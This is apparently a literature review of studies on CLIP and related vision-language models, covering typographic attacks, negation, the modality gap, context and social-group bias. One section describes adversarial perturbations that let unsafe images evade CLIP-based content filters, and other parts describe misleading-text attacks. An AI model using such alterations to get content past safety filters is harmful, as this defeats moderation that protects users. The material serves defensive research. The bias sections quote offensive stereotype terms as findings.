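When CLIP follows the writing in an image, it may be responding to the word's meaning, as with "trash", or simply matching the letters to the same string in the prompt. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) shows that the second happens. The study tested CLIP on images of colour words in mismatched ink, then on the invented word "zarp" in ten ink colours, with "zarp" added to the possible answers. CLIP matched the picture to "zarp" even though the word has no meaning. Arias and colleagues found that the prompt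 affects how often CLIP follows the writing. When word, ink and background all had different colours, CLIP chose the colour named by the word 59.5% of the time with the prompt "The word is written in", and 85.2% with "The text says".

No published study seems to have run such a test with emotional or threatening words. The test would have to separate the two processes, because the letters alone could explain why CLIP prefers the prompt "joy" for a picture with "joy" printed on it. A higher score for the prompt "a happy person", or on a probe fitted to pleasantness ratings of photographs without writing, would be better evidence that the word had changed the valence reading.

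CLIP seems to use partly separate parts of its network to read text and recognize objects. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked for this separation in attention heads, the parallel parts of a transformer layer that move information between patches of the picture. They learned a sparse dictionary for each head. In some heads, the entries responded to pictures that looked nothing alike but contained similar writing. Turning those heads' attention away from the picture's patches improved object recognition on pictures with misleading text by up to 46.9% across five CLIP models, and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most about 1%. A second version of the method intervenes only when a head is more active than it normally is on pictures without text.

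*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* describes two other defences. One averages the original weights with those of a model retrained on such pictures, and the other inserts a learned token before the category name in the prompt.

All of these defences treat the writing as noise, which makes sense for recognising a clock but less sense for valence. Writing can be what makes a photograph offensive, as with a slur painted on a door, and Q16 correctly flagged obscene writing on a pay phone. Switching off the reading heads would probably protect a detector from a misleading note but also stop it from picking up the slur.

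### Phrasing the prompt

Widhoelzl and Takmaz measured the effect of wording on emotion by comparing three types of prompt. Besides the abstract pictures themselves, they classified the reasons that annotators had written for their choices, by comparing each written reason with the prompts in CLIP's text encoder. These are the results for the larger model (ViT-L/14):

| Prompt for sadness | Pictures | Written reasons |
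|---|---|---|
| "sadness" | 14.1% | 45.0% |
| "an image that elicits sadness" | 20.2% | 44.7% |
| "an image that conveys a profound sense of melancholy" | 29.1% | 27.4% |

For the written reasons, the prompts began with "a sentence" instead of "an image". The most elaborate prompts doubled the accuracy on pictures but were by far the worst for text. One likely cause is that annotators often named the emotion they were explaining. A reason that contains the word "anger" is easy to match with the prompt "anger" but harder with "fiery intensity", the third set's wording for anger.

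The sentence around the emotion word may matter less than the word itself. *CLIP-AUTT* (2026), a study of emotion recognition from faces in video, tried several templates with the same emotion names and found that most performed similarly. The template "a person with an expression of [emotion]" was consistently best, especially for subtle expressions.

Tests on pareidolia, the effect of seeing a face that isn't there, show how misleading a single prompt set can be. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) used photographs of everyday things that seem to have a face, such as wood grain or an electrical outlet. The main comparison covers 400 face-like regions that annotators had read as an animal, a cartoon, an alien or something else not human. CLIP had to label each region "human" or one of those four alternatives. The controls were a piece of background from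 the same photograph, the region cut into tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch of the region's average colour. The table shows how often ViT-L/14 picked "human".

| Wording of the categories | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 58.8% | 24.5% | 67.8% | 87.8% |
| Each described as a kind of face | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Widened to include face-like patterns | 16.5% | 10.5% | 81.5% | 27.8% |
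| Four texts per category | 35.5% | 19.5% | 19.8% | 0.0% |

With the first two wordings, CLIP chose "human" even more often for a patch of plain colour than for the face-like region, so the first column alone doesn't show that CLIP often takes these objects for human faces. The face-like region scored higher than all three controls only in the last row, where the texts for "other" describe concrete things such as textures.

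Chen and colleagues asked what kind of being the face belongs to, not whether it looks angry or menacing, so their study has no direct result on valence. But their controls would work just as well for emotion. If a classifier labels both a face and its shuffled tiles "angry", the label comes from the colours or the prompts, not the expression.

### "Not dangerous"

A search for "a dog that is not dangerous" may return dangerous dogs. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) had CLIP models choose the correct description of a picture from four options. On one set of photographs, OpenAI's CLIP scored 82% when the correct description named something in the picture, but only 3% when the correct description stated that something was absent.

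The 3% score is well below the 25% expected from guessing, which could happen if the text encoder mostly ignores the word "not". For a picture of a dog, "This image does not include a cat" is correct and "This image does not include a dog" is false. With the "not" ignored, the false sentence would match the picture better because it mentions a dog, and the model would choose it nearly every time.

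The same reasoning applies to qualities such as danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "a dangerous dog" has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with a picture of a snarling dog and 0.24 with a picture of a sleeping one. If adding "not" changes these to 0.29 and 0.24, a search for a dog that is not dangerous still ranks the snarling dog first. The two prompts have nearly the same vector, so they rank pictures in nearly the same order.

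Larger models were no better at this, and neither was SigLIP. Two models trained on medical images also did worse with negation. Their accuracy was 16 and 33 points lower when they had to decide whether or not an X-ray showed a certain lung condition than when they had to choose between two named conditions.

The training captions are the most likely cause of CLIP's difficulty with negation. People usually write captions about what is in a picture, and *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that at most 0.7% of captions contain a negation. According to *Know "No" Better* (2025), many of the captions that do contain one don't match their picture well, so CLIP has little chance to learn what "not" means. A set phrase such as "not amused" might be an exception, since people use it to name a facial expression.

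Most of this evidence concerns objects and medical findings. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) distinguishes negating something the picture shows from negating something it lacks. It describes a benchmark for the second case that covers actions and attributes as well as objects. "Dangerous" is an attribute, so the problem probably extends to it, but a test with words for threat or emotion would be more convincing.

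Using an antonym is probably safer than using "not". Given the prompts "positive" and "negative", CLIP sorted the SMID photographs fairly well before any tuning, which it couldn't have done if it treated opposites as equivalent. But an antonym often means something slightly different from the negated word. For example, an empty sky is not dangerous, though "a safe place" hardly describes it.

Researchers have also tried to teach CLIP to handle negation. Alhamoud and colleagues retrained CLIP models on millions of synthetic captions with negations, which raised accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by 28% according to the paper's abstract and 40% according to its introduction. *Not Just What's There* argues that such retraining can damage what the model has already learned, and instead adds a separate negation component to an unchanged CLIP. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language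 Models* (2026) found that some models retrained for negation returned pictures unrelated to the query. It also examines whether CLIP already has a direction for negation that one could use to correct its vectors. If it does, that direction could be combined with a valence direction to handle phrases like "not dangerous".

### Why one valence axis may not fit both pictures and sentences

CLIP puts pictures and sentences in one space, but the picture vectors lie in one region and the sentence vectors in another, a separation known as the modality gap. So a photograph is typically more similar to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption.

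CLIP's training does little to close it, because the loss compares pictures only with texts, never with other pictures. Suppose we add the same vector c to every text vector. Ignoring the rescaling to length 1, the score of image i with text j becomes

$$I_i\cdot(T_j+c) = I_i\cdot T_j + I_i\cdot c$$

Adding the same vector c to every text embedding changes every text's score for image i by the same amount, $I_i\cdot c$, so the half of the loss that picks the right text for an image is unaffected. The half that picks the right image for a text is also unaffected if all images have the same value along c. The texts can therefore be far from the images without increasing the loss.

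Now take a valence regression $w\cdot f+b$ fitted on pictures and apply it to sentences. Write $\mu_I$ and $\mu_T$ for the average picture vector and the average sentence vector. The predictions for sentences then contain an offset of

$$w\cdot(\mu_T-\mu_I)$$

If this offset is −0.8 on a seven-point scale, every sentence will seem 0.8 points less pleasant than it should. The sentences' ranking doesn't change, and subtracting each group's average removes the offset. The offset also cancels when one compares two prompts for the same picture, which is why zero-shot classification works despite the gap.

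Subtracting averages does not help if pictures and sentences vary in valence along different directions. Prompts would then miss information about valence that a regression on the pictures can use. This could be why comparing abstract pictures with similar pictures predicted their emotion labels much better than prompts did, though the prompts may instead have been badly worded.

A direct test would fit one direction in CLIP's embedding space to the valence ratings of OASIS pictures and another to the valence ratings of words in the NRC-VAD lexicon. If the two directions were similar, and each could rank the other's items by valence after centring, it would be reasonable to speak of "the valence axis of CLIP". If not, a study that measures the valence of pictures with words would be using a different axis from one that uses picture ratings.

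### Changes too small to see

Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can alter it in ways that people don't notice but that change its CLIP vector a lot. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on pornographic images in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. Their detector gave each picture the label of the most similar picture in a small labelled collection.

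With an ordinary CLIP model, the detector recognised 91.6% of the unsafe pictures, but only 4.2% after such alterations. Croce and colleagues then used an encoder adversarially trained to give an altered picture nearly the same vector as the original. With this encoder, the detector recognised 92.2% of the unaltered unsafe pictures and 75.0% of the altered ones.

Altering harmless pictures so that the detector would label them unsafe worked better. The adversarially trained encoder labelled 88.6% of the harmless pictures correctly before the alterations and 50.6% after. The robust models also lose some accuracy on ordinary classification tasks.

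The researchers also tested the detector that the makers of the LAION datasets used to filter their data. It caught 99.6% of unsafe pictures in normal conditions but only 28.2% of altered ones. Combining it with the robust encoder raised detection of altered unsafe pictures to 91.0%, but the combination accepted only 9.3% of altered harmless pictures.

These figures are for sexual content. The weakness probably extends to pleasantness and threat, because the alterations move the whole vector, and every valence direction is read from that vector. The size of the effect could differ between directions.

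Croce and colleagues also started from a grey image and changed it to match the vector of a real picture. Ordinary CLIP produced only noise, while the adversarially trained model produced recognisable content. Evidently, many images that look meaningless to people have the same vector as a meaningful one. This is another reason to be careful about inferring CLIP's associations from optimised pictures, such as those Kazemi and colleagues made by inverting CLIP.

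### The same object in a different setting

A rifle is less threatening in a museum case than in the street, and tears at a wedding are usually happy. Testing whether a valence feature accounts for setting requires keeping the object fixed and changing its surroundings.

A lower threat score for the museum picture would not be enough, because museums may lower the score of everything in them. The test needs a second, harmless object for comparison. With T for the threat score, the quantity of interest is

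$$D=\big[T(\text{rifle, street})-T(\text{rifle, museum})\big]-\big[T(\text{vase, street})-T(\text{vase, museum})\big]$$

Suppose people rate the rifle 6 in the street and 2 in the museum, and the vase 1.5 in the street and 1 in the museum. Then D is (6 − 2) − (1.5 − 1) = 3.5. A feature that only adds a value for the object to a value for the place gives a D of zero, however well it predicts average ratings over a large collection.

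Q16's results on ImageNet give a rough idea of how much the object alone matters. ImageNet has about 1,330 pictures per category, so if these categories are of average size, Q16 flagged about 59% of the guillotine pictures and 55% of the revolver pictures, compared with 3% of all pictures. The object clearly makes a flag much more likely, but Q16 left many pictures in both categories unflagged. The published counts don't show whether these were drawings, pictures of museum pieces or photographs in which the weapon was small.

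Tears at a wedding are a harder case than the rifle, because the setting has to turn a negative cue into a positive one. If the feature is additive, tears lower the pleasantness score of every scene by the same amount, so a crying bride always scores below a dry-eyed one, even though many people would rate the crying bride as more pleasant.

CLIP probably gives operations and stabbings quite different vectors, because its training captions describe them in different words. But a valence direction also depends on which pictures people rated. If a collection contains many wounds and hardly any operations, it provides little basis for a regression to treat blood in an operating theatre differently, even if CLIP's vectors make that possible.

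## Which social groups are placed near negative or threatening words?

The strongest link researchers have found between a social group and a threat in CLIP and similar models is between Muslims or people who look Middle Eastern and terrorism. It appears in single neurons, in pictures of written words and in comparisons of thousands of faces. For other groups, the results depend on the words and photographs researchers choose, and some contradict familiar stereotypes.

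### How an association test works

An association test measures whether an embedding is more similar to one set of words or images than to another. It is based on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists compare how quickly people pair different stimuli.

The single-category version looks at one item at a time. For a photograph of a face x, a set P of pleasant words and a set U of unpleasant words, the effect size is

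$$d(x)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{p\in P}\cos(x,p)-\operatorname{mean}_{u\in U}\cos(x,u)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in P\cup U}\cos(x,w)}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the face's cosines with all the words. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

Suppose a face has cosines of 0.24 and 0.22 with two pleasant words, and 0.21 and 0.19 with two unpleasant ones. The averages are 0.23 and 0.20, and the standard deviation of the four cosines is about 0.0208, so

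$$d=\frac{0.23-0.20}{0.0208}\approx 1.44$$

This is a very large effect by the usual convention, though the averages differ by only 0.03. It shows that both pleasant words fit the face better than both unpleasant ones, but not how much better, because the division removes the scale. If the four cosines were ten times closer together, with averages 0.003 apart, the effect size would still be 1.44. But a zero-shot classifier with a scale factor of 100 would give one prompt about 20 times the probability of the other if their cosines differed by 0.03, and only 1.35 times if they differed by 0.003.

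The example isn't statistically significant either. Researchers usually check significance with a permutation test, which reassigns the items to the two sets in every possible way and counts how often the result is at least as extreme. Four words can be split into a pleasant pair and an unpleasant pair in only six ways, so chance would produce the most extreme arrangement one time in six. With 25 words on each side, as in the lists Ghate and colleagues use, there are over 100 trillion arrangements, and much weaker patterns can be significant.

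The effect size for one face also can't show whether a model associates the person's social group with unpleasant words, because pleasant words might fit almost every portrait better than unpleasant ones. Researchers therefore compare groups of faces, but the groups may differ in expression, lighting or clothing as well as in race or gender.

Many studies turn the test round. They keep one word w fixed and compare the faces of a group G with all other faces:

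$$d(w,G)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in G}\cos(w,x)-\operatorname{mean}_{x\notin G}\cos(w,x)}{\operatorname{std}_{x}\cos(w,x)}$$

The denominator is now the spread across faces instead of words, so values from the two versions are not comparable.

### Do the tests agree with human ratings?

An association test should give sensible results on things that people evaluate alike before anyone trusts its results on people. Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, checked this on videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They embedded 20 frames of each five-second clip with CLIP's image encoder and averaged the vectors. For the attribute sets, they used clips instead of words, with 30 generated from pleasant words such as "freedom" and "friend" and 30 from unpleasant ones such as "filth" and "murder".

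They then generated clips of ten themes from the OASIS picture collection, such as lakes, penguins, war and tumours. The effect sizes correlated at .91 with people's average valence ratings. In a two-group version of the test, flowers were closer to pleasantness than insects were (d = 1.54), and musical instruments were closer than weapons (d = 1.18).

The correlation of .91 between ratings and effect sizes is less impressive than it looks, because the themes tested were five of the most pleasant and five of the most unpleasant. Every effect size has the right sign, but labelling each theme "pleasant" or "unpleasant", without any ratings, also gives a correlation of .91. Among the five unpleasant themes, the correlation between ratings and effect sizes is only about .04. People rated war and tumours almost the same (1.39 and 1.40 on the seven-point scale), while the test gave −0.93 for war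 and −0.23 for tumours. The test can therefore separate very pleasant themes from very unpleasant ones, but this check doesn't show that it can rank themes within either group. Differences between social groups are presumably much subtler than the difference between themes such as lakes and war.

In the same study, human evaluators saw men in more than 27 of the 30 clips of doctors, yet the test showed no association between doctors and men (d = −0.04). Sun and colleagues attribute this to clothing and other details that the clips of doctors shared with one another but not with the clips of ordinary men and women. When they specified "male doctor" and "female doctor" in the prompts for the comparison clips, the effect size rose above 0.8. The effect size can therefore miss a strong pattern or reflect something other than the group.

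In the test on people, clips of European Americans were closer to pleasantness than clips of African Americans (d = 1.13), and clips of women were closer than clips of men (d = 1.07). Clips of African American women were much closer to pleasantness than clips of European American men (d = 1.35) and did not differ significantly from clips of European American women.

These results reflect both how Sora depicts people and how CLIP embeds the clips. If Sora gives Black men sterner expressions, their clips could score as less pleasant in CLIP even if CLIP doesn't respond to race. If Sora mostly generates white people for the prompt "a friend", white faces will be more similar to the pleasant clips because of skin colour alone. Using photographs of real people removes Sora's influence, but differences in expression can still affect the results.

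### Neurons that join a group to a threat

Goh's team found a CLIP neuron that links terrorism with Islam. It responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack", "Horror" and "Afraid", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim".

To check that this was not a quirk of one neuron, the team compared whole activation vectors for pictures of words. Any two such pictures have very similar vectors because both show black letters on a white background. The raw cosine of about 0.98 between "Terrorism" and "Muslim" was therefore almost no evidence about their meaning. To correct for this, the team subtracted the average vector of 10,000 English words from each vector. "Terrorist" and "Muslims" then had a cosine of 0.52. This value is less informative than its rank. It was the highest that the team observed between "Terrorist" and any word that doesn't contain "terror", including words for weapons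 or violence.

Vectors that represent topics could place Muslims near threatening words even if no captions insult Muslims, because news stories that reject the association also mention both. The effect on a classifier could still be much the same as if the captions were insulting, because a picture of one topic would activate a neuron that also counts as evidence for the other.

OpenAI reports three further cases from the same research: a Middle East neuron associated with terrorism, an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI compares the last one to earlier photo-tagging incidents that it considers unacceptable. That neuron might be responding partly to darkness in the picture, but the result would be just as harmful in a photo-labelling system.

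Unexpectedly, the East Africa neuron, which responds to African country names and to people of African descent, had many of its strongest negative activations for military vehicles and handguns. The team suggests that the neuron may have learned an anti-association, since Ghana, the country name that activates it most, has a better peace ranking than most African countries. Later layers receive a zero for such pictures, so the neuron doesn't link Africans to weapons, but it can't count as evidence against a weapon either.

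Goh's team also found neurons for social groups in the codes it derived for emotion words. The neurons that raise the score of "pressured" include one for Asian culture, those for "confident" include one for overweight people, and those for "accepted" include one for LGBT symbols. A photograph with Asian cultural content should therefore match the sentence "i am feeling pressured" slightly better than an otherwise identical photograph without it. The team calls these associations problematic spurious correlations.

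These codes put minorities near pleasant words, such as "confident" and "accepted", as well as near negative emotions. They probably reflect what people write about online, such as body confidence, the acceptance of gay people and pressure in Asian schools or families. The published codes don't show how much the group-related neurons change the scores of real photographs.

### Sorting faces into insulting categories

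In 2021, Radford and colleagues tested how CLIP classifies faces when the available labels include insults. They used FairFace, a collection of photographs roughly balanced across seven racial groups. CLIP had to assign each face to one of 14 combinations of race and gender, one of three crime-related categories, or a non-human category. The table shows the percentages of faces it assigned to the crime-related and non-human categories.

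| Faces labelled in FairFace as | Crime-related | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave a crime-related label to White faces more often than to Black ones, which is the opposite of the stereotype. A face gets a crime label when that label fits better than all the others, and the correct label, "white", fits badly, so CLIP doesn't necessarily place White faces especially close to words for crime. When Radford and colleagues had CLIP identify race by prompt alone, it was right for 58% of White faces and 91% of the others. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, also found that "a photo of a person" matched about half of the White faces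 in their main collection better than the same prompt with the race added, compared with only 1% of Black faces. People rarely write "white" in a caption, so CLIP has had few examples connecting the word with White faces.

When a label fits poorly, CLIP is more likely to choose another, which could explain why it put so many White faces in the crime categories. Poor fit can't explain the non-human results, because it should have put White faces in those categories too. Instead, CLIP put Black faces there almost three times as often, which is also consistent with OpenAI's neuron for dark-skinned people and gorillas.

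The percentages depend on the list of categories. Radford and colleagues warn that a developer can define any category and CLIP will return some result. CLIP could not assign a crime label to any face if the list had none. The test therefore shows what could happen in a badly designed application.

### The closest words for each group

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, searched more widely, with 374 words in ten categories such as crime, occupation and appearance. They put each word into a short caption, compared it with the FairFace photographs, and calculated the second effect size above, which compares one racial group with everyone else. Their main model was a large OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B. These are the words with the highest effect size for each group in two of the categories:

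| Faces | Crime and justice | Geography and media |
|---|---|---|
| White | psychopath (0.32) | sassy (0.52) |
| Black | felon (0.37) | ghetto (0.42) |
| Latino | gang-related (0.20) | immigrant (0.28) |
| Middle Eastern | terrorist (1.05) | barbaric (0.32) |
| East Asian | abnormal (0.40) | oriental (1.14) |

The method partly explains why the top words read like a list of ethnic stereotypes. The crime list consists mostly of unpleasant words, so any group's top word was likely to be unpleasant, as with "psychopath" for White faces. The researchers also chose words they thought could be harmful if a model linked them to a group. The effect sizes are more informative than the fact that each group has an insulting top word.

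An effect size of 0.37 means that the cosines for the two sets of faces overlap heavily. If they follow a bell curve with the same spread in both sets, a randomly chosen Black face is closer to "felon" than a randomly chosen other face about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no association. For Middle Eastern faces and "terrorist", the figure is about 78%. This association is strong, and it agrees with what Goh's team found in a different model with different training data. Only "oriental" for East Asian faces has a higher value in the table, and that word mostly describes a region, though many people find it offensive.

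Some of the other top words look more like topics than judgements. The stereotype word closest to Black faces was "racist" (0.40), and the closest word on education and employment was "underrepresented" (0.39). "Racist" is probably close because captions that contain it often accompany pictures of Black people when discussing racism against them. "Felon" could be close partly for a similar reason, such as articles about unequal sentencing. A picture-search tool would not distinguish topics from judgements, and Hamidieh and colleagues worry about uses in policing and surveillance.

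The gender results allow a stronger conclusion than the racial ones because FairFace has only two gender labels, so an effect size for women is the negative of the one for men. The crime word closest to women was "abnormal", with an effect size of just 0.02, so practically every crime-related word was at least as close to men's faces as to women's. "Terrorist" was much closer to men's (0.75). Women did worse in the behaviour category, where their closest word was "bossy" (0.60), while men's was "ambitious" (0.53).

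The calculation also ignores differences in how well each group's faces match captions in general. Hausladen and colleagues found that, in one of OpenAI's models, faces of Black men had lower cosines than those of other groups even with neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person", while Asian women had higher ones. A similar offset in OpenCLIP would lower every word's effect size for Black faces. Even the political word closest to Black faces, "populist", scored −0.07, so all the political words fitted other people's faces better. If OpenCLIP has this offset, the 0.37 for "felon" understates how much the word itself adds.

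### Changing one feature of a face at a time

FairFace photographs come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and people in different groups may smile, pose or light their pictures differently. An association between race and unpleasant words could therefore result from differences in facial expression. Hausladen and colleagues used artificial faces in which only one feature changes at a time to separate these influences.

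The faces came from a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator. The researchers turned each of 100 random faces into six versions, a man and a woman for each of three groups (Asian, Black and White), with everything else as similar as possible. They then varied age, smiling, lighting and head position separately, which gave 30 pictures of each version and 18,000 in all. Nine people rated each feature of each picture, and their ratings suggest that the changes worked equally well for all groups.

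The words came from two psychological theories of how people judge strangers. One theory uses warmth and competence. The other uses agency ("powerful" or "powerless"), communion ("friendly" or "threatening") and belief ("liberal" or "traditional"), and each of these has two opposite word lists. To remove the offset between groups, the researchers subtracted each face's similarity to the same prompt without the adjective. For a face x, a list of adjectives A and a set of sentence templates T, the score is

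$$\Delta(x,A)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A,\;t\in T}\big[\cos(x,t(a))-\cos(x,t(\varnothing))\big]$$

where t(a) is a template such as "a photo of a friendly person" and t(∅) is "a photo of a person". They used OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

The first test compared pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect, to measure how much each feature changes the scores. Switching to a different starting face made the biggest difference, so two people of the same race and gender differed more than two versions of one person. Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. A smile and ten years of age can't be measured in the same unit, so the exact order depends partly on how big a change the researchers counted as one step. But expression clearly affects the scores enough to distort a comparison between groups if one group smiles more.

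A smile also has a different kind of effect from lighting or pose. The table shows the correlation between scores on opposite word lists as one feature varied. A correlation near −1 means that one list's score rose as the other's fell.

| Opposite word lists | Smiling | Lighting | Head position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: powerful / powerless | −0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Communion: friendly / threatening | −0.54 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
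| Belief: progressive / conservative | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Changes in lighting and head position moved the scores for opposite word lists in the same direction. Hausladen and colleagues take this to mean that lighting and head position affect how legible a face is, not how CLIP evaluates it. For agency and communion, smiling moved the face towards the good words and away from the bad ones, though the correlation for communion was not statistically significant with only ten levels of smiling. For belief, where neither list is more positive than the other, smiling raised both scores. The smiling results are fairly convincing evidence that ViT-B/32 represents something evaluative in a face, because everything else in the picture was meant to stay the same.

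### Black women and Asian men

The effect of smiling varied between groups, most notably for Black women. When they frowned, their faces scored lowest of any group on seven of the eight word lists. As they smiled more, their scores on warmth, competence, friendly words and conservative words rose faster than any other group's. Their competence score was the lowest of the six groups at the least smiling level and the highest at the most smiling level.

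If a person did this, we would say they judged Black women by their expression more than they judged others by theirs. But frowning Black women were further than any other group from the words in the seven lists, including the list with "untrustworthy", "dishonest" and "threatening", so this isn't simply a case of placing them near negative words. Adding almost any adjective to "a photo of a person" seems to have made the prompt fit their frowning faces worse, which resembles the effect of poor lighting more than a negative evaluation.

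Asian men were closest to the "threatening" list and also had the highest scores for "powerful" and for conservative words, another case of a group scoring high on both pleasant and unpleasant traits. Smiling lowered the "threatening" score for men of all three races but raised it for Asian and Black women. For White women, the score first fell and then rose. Hausladen and colleagues call the increase paradoxical and offer it as a hypothesis to test on people. Earlier research on how people judge honesty found a gender difference for unsmiling faces but none for smiling ones.

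CLIP's warmth score for Black women was high in youth, fell towards middle age and then rose again, while the score for White women did roughly the reverse. Competence scores fell with age for White and Black women, more steeply for Black women, and stayed about the same for men. The warmth scores differ from human judgements in one study, where raters saw White women as less warm in middle age than in youth. In CLIP, this drop appeared for Black women but not for White women.

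The age patterns were far less clear in FairFace and UTKFace, another large set of real photographs. Neither set labels expression, so only the age results could be compared. According to Hausladen and colleagues, uncontrolled lighting, pose and expression in real photographs add enough noise to hide the differences. This is plausible because those features changed the scores considerably in the controlled pictures.

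The generator could also be responsible if it draws Black women's smiles or wrinkles slightly differently from other women's, in ways that human raters didn't notice but that affected CLIP's output. The researchers found that the artificial faces gave similar values to real ones on six common bias measures, but those are overall averages and don't test whether CLIP processes a Black woman's generated smile as it would a real one. They also found small brightness differences between the racial groups and corrected a separate link between smiling and brightness. The best way to decide between the two explanations would be to use photographs of real people who pose with several expressions. All of these results concern one CLIP model, and the researchers warn against assuming that they hold for others.

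### Good and bad words lie close together

Hausladen and colleagues found that "friendly" and "unfriendly" do not lie in clearly different places in the text space, so a high cosine between a face and "unfriendly" doesn't mean that the face looks unfriendly.

If CLIP sorted these adjectives by valence, words on the same list, such as "friendly" and "sincere", would have a higher average cosine than words on opposite lists, such as "friendly" and "dishonest". None of the six comparisons showed a significant difference. Each list contains only four to six adjectives, which gives at most 15 pairs within a list, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected, but the opposites are evidently not far apart.

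One can write the vectors of two opposite prompts as m + g and m − g, where m is what they share and g is the difference in evaluation. Ignoring the rescaling to length 1, the similarity of a face x to the negative prompt is

$$x\cdot(m-g)=x\cdot m-x\cdot g$$

If m is much longer than g, the first term can dominate. A face may be close to "unfriendly" only because it fits prompts about sociability, in which case it will also be close to "friendly". Subtracting its similarity to the negative prompt from its similarity to the positive one leaves 2x·g, which measures only the evaluation.

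The single-category test with pleasant and unpleasant words does this subtraction, at least approximately, but studies that score one word or one list at a time do not. These include Hamidieh and colleagues' analysis of top words and Hausladen and colleagues' analysis of separate word lists. Hausladen and colleagues avoided combining opposites because nobody had confirmed that CLIP treats them as opposites. The missing subtraction helps explain how Asian men could score highest on both "powerful" and "threatening". "Terrorist" and "felon" have no obvious opposites to subtract, but comparing them with other words for violence or law, such as "soldier" or "judge", would at least show whether the association is with the crime or the whole subject.

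CLIP may still be able to tell good from bad even though these words are close together. Cosine similarity sums over all 512 coordinates, so words can have similar vectors overall and still differ consistently along one direction. The smiling results suggest that such a direction exists, as does the fact that the prompts "positive" and "negative" could sort the SMID photographs before any tuning.

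### Ambiguous scenes and free descriptions

If images of a social group are close to a word such as "felon", a model that writes answers might describe a harmless scene as a crime. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested this with pictures of ambiguous situations, such as a person in a ski mask who could be a skier or a robber. They used the image generator Midjourney to make four nearly identical pictures of each situation, one each of a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman.

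The researchers gave the pictures to four chat models built on existing image encoders such as CLIP's: LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4. For ten possibly criminal situations, they asked the models to choose between an innocent and a criminal reading. They repeated each question three times and scored innocent answers as 1, criminal ones as −1 and anything else as 0. None of the models showed a significant difference between Black and white people.

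That is evidence against a strong and general association between Black people and crime in these models, but the test was small. Each model gave 60 answers per racial group, from only 20 pictures. If the answers were independent and about half of them were criminal, the share of criminal answers would have to differ between groups by about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant. Using matched pictures makes the test more sensitive, but repeating the same question on the same picture adds little information.

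Other questions did show differences. The researchers used 20 everyday situations to ask about social status, such as whether the person was wealthy or poor. Three of the four models tended to give white people higher status, and the difference was significant for two of them. All four chose the suburbs over the inner city as the person's home more often for white people than for Black people, and this difference was significant in some cases.

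Differences also appeared when the models could describe the crime-related pictures freely. Fraser and Kiritchenko asked for descriptions, stories and first-person accounts, and looked for words that a model used much more for one of the four people. They saw clear bias against Black men or Black women in three of the ten situations. When the person wore an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models used crime or prison words especially often for the Black man, three did for the white man, and none did for the white woman. One model described her as a professional who felt confident in her orange suit. In a courtroom scene, some models associated Black men or Black women with crime, but none made that association for the white man or woman.

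Some of the errors were serious. mPLUG-Owl mentioned a gun that wasn't there in pictures of Black people with a baseball bat or a ski mask. In one exception, miniGPT-4 described only the white man in the ski mask as a criminal. This part of the study is mostly qualitative, and with ten situations and four models, some differences in word use would occur by chance.

The two types of question allow different errors. A choice between "skier" and "robber" limits the answer to two words, and ski masks or bats may determine the choice regardless of who is in the picture. A free description can also include an invented past, motive or weapon. Fraser and Kiritchenko note that the bias could come from the image encoder, the language model or the training that joins them, but they did not test these separately. Replacing each picture with a short written description, such as "a Black man in an orange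 jumpsuit", would show how much of the difference remains without the image encoder.

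## Where do the biased associations come from, and can they be removed?

Training data predicts a CLIP model's associations better than the model's size or architecture does. In LAION-400M, a large public training collection, captions with crime words accompany pictures of Middle Eastern and Black people disproportionately often. Methods for removing group information from the vectors make search results more balanced and can do so with little loss of accuracy, but it is unclear whether they also remove the good or bad associations.

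### The same tests on 131 models

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) reports 26 two-group association tests, such as flowers against insects, on 131 CLIP models, the largest with about 5 billion parameters. The pleasant and unpleasant items were the 25 highest-rated and 25 lowest-rated pictures in OASIS, or the corresponding words from the NRC-VAD lexicon. The groups were also either pictures or text, which gives four combinations.

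The table shows the average effect size and its standard deviation. A positive value means the first group is closer to the pleasant items. The last column gives typical human results on the Implicit Association Test, though the sizes aren't directly comparable.

| Groups | CLIP models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | 1.34 ± 0.45 | 1.35 |
| Instruments / weapons | 1.49 ± 0.39 | 1.66 |
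| Women / men | 0.36 ± 0.46 | 0.02 and 0.44 |
| European Americans / African Americans | 0.25 ± 0.55 | 1.17 |
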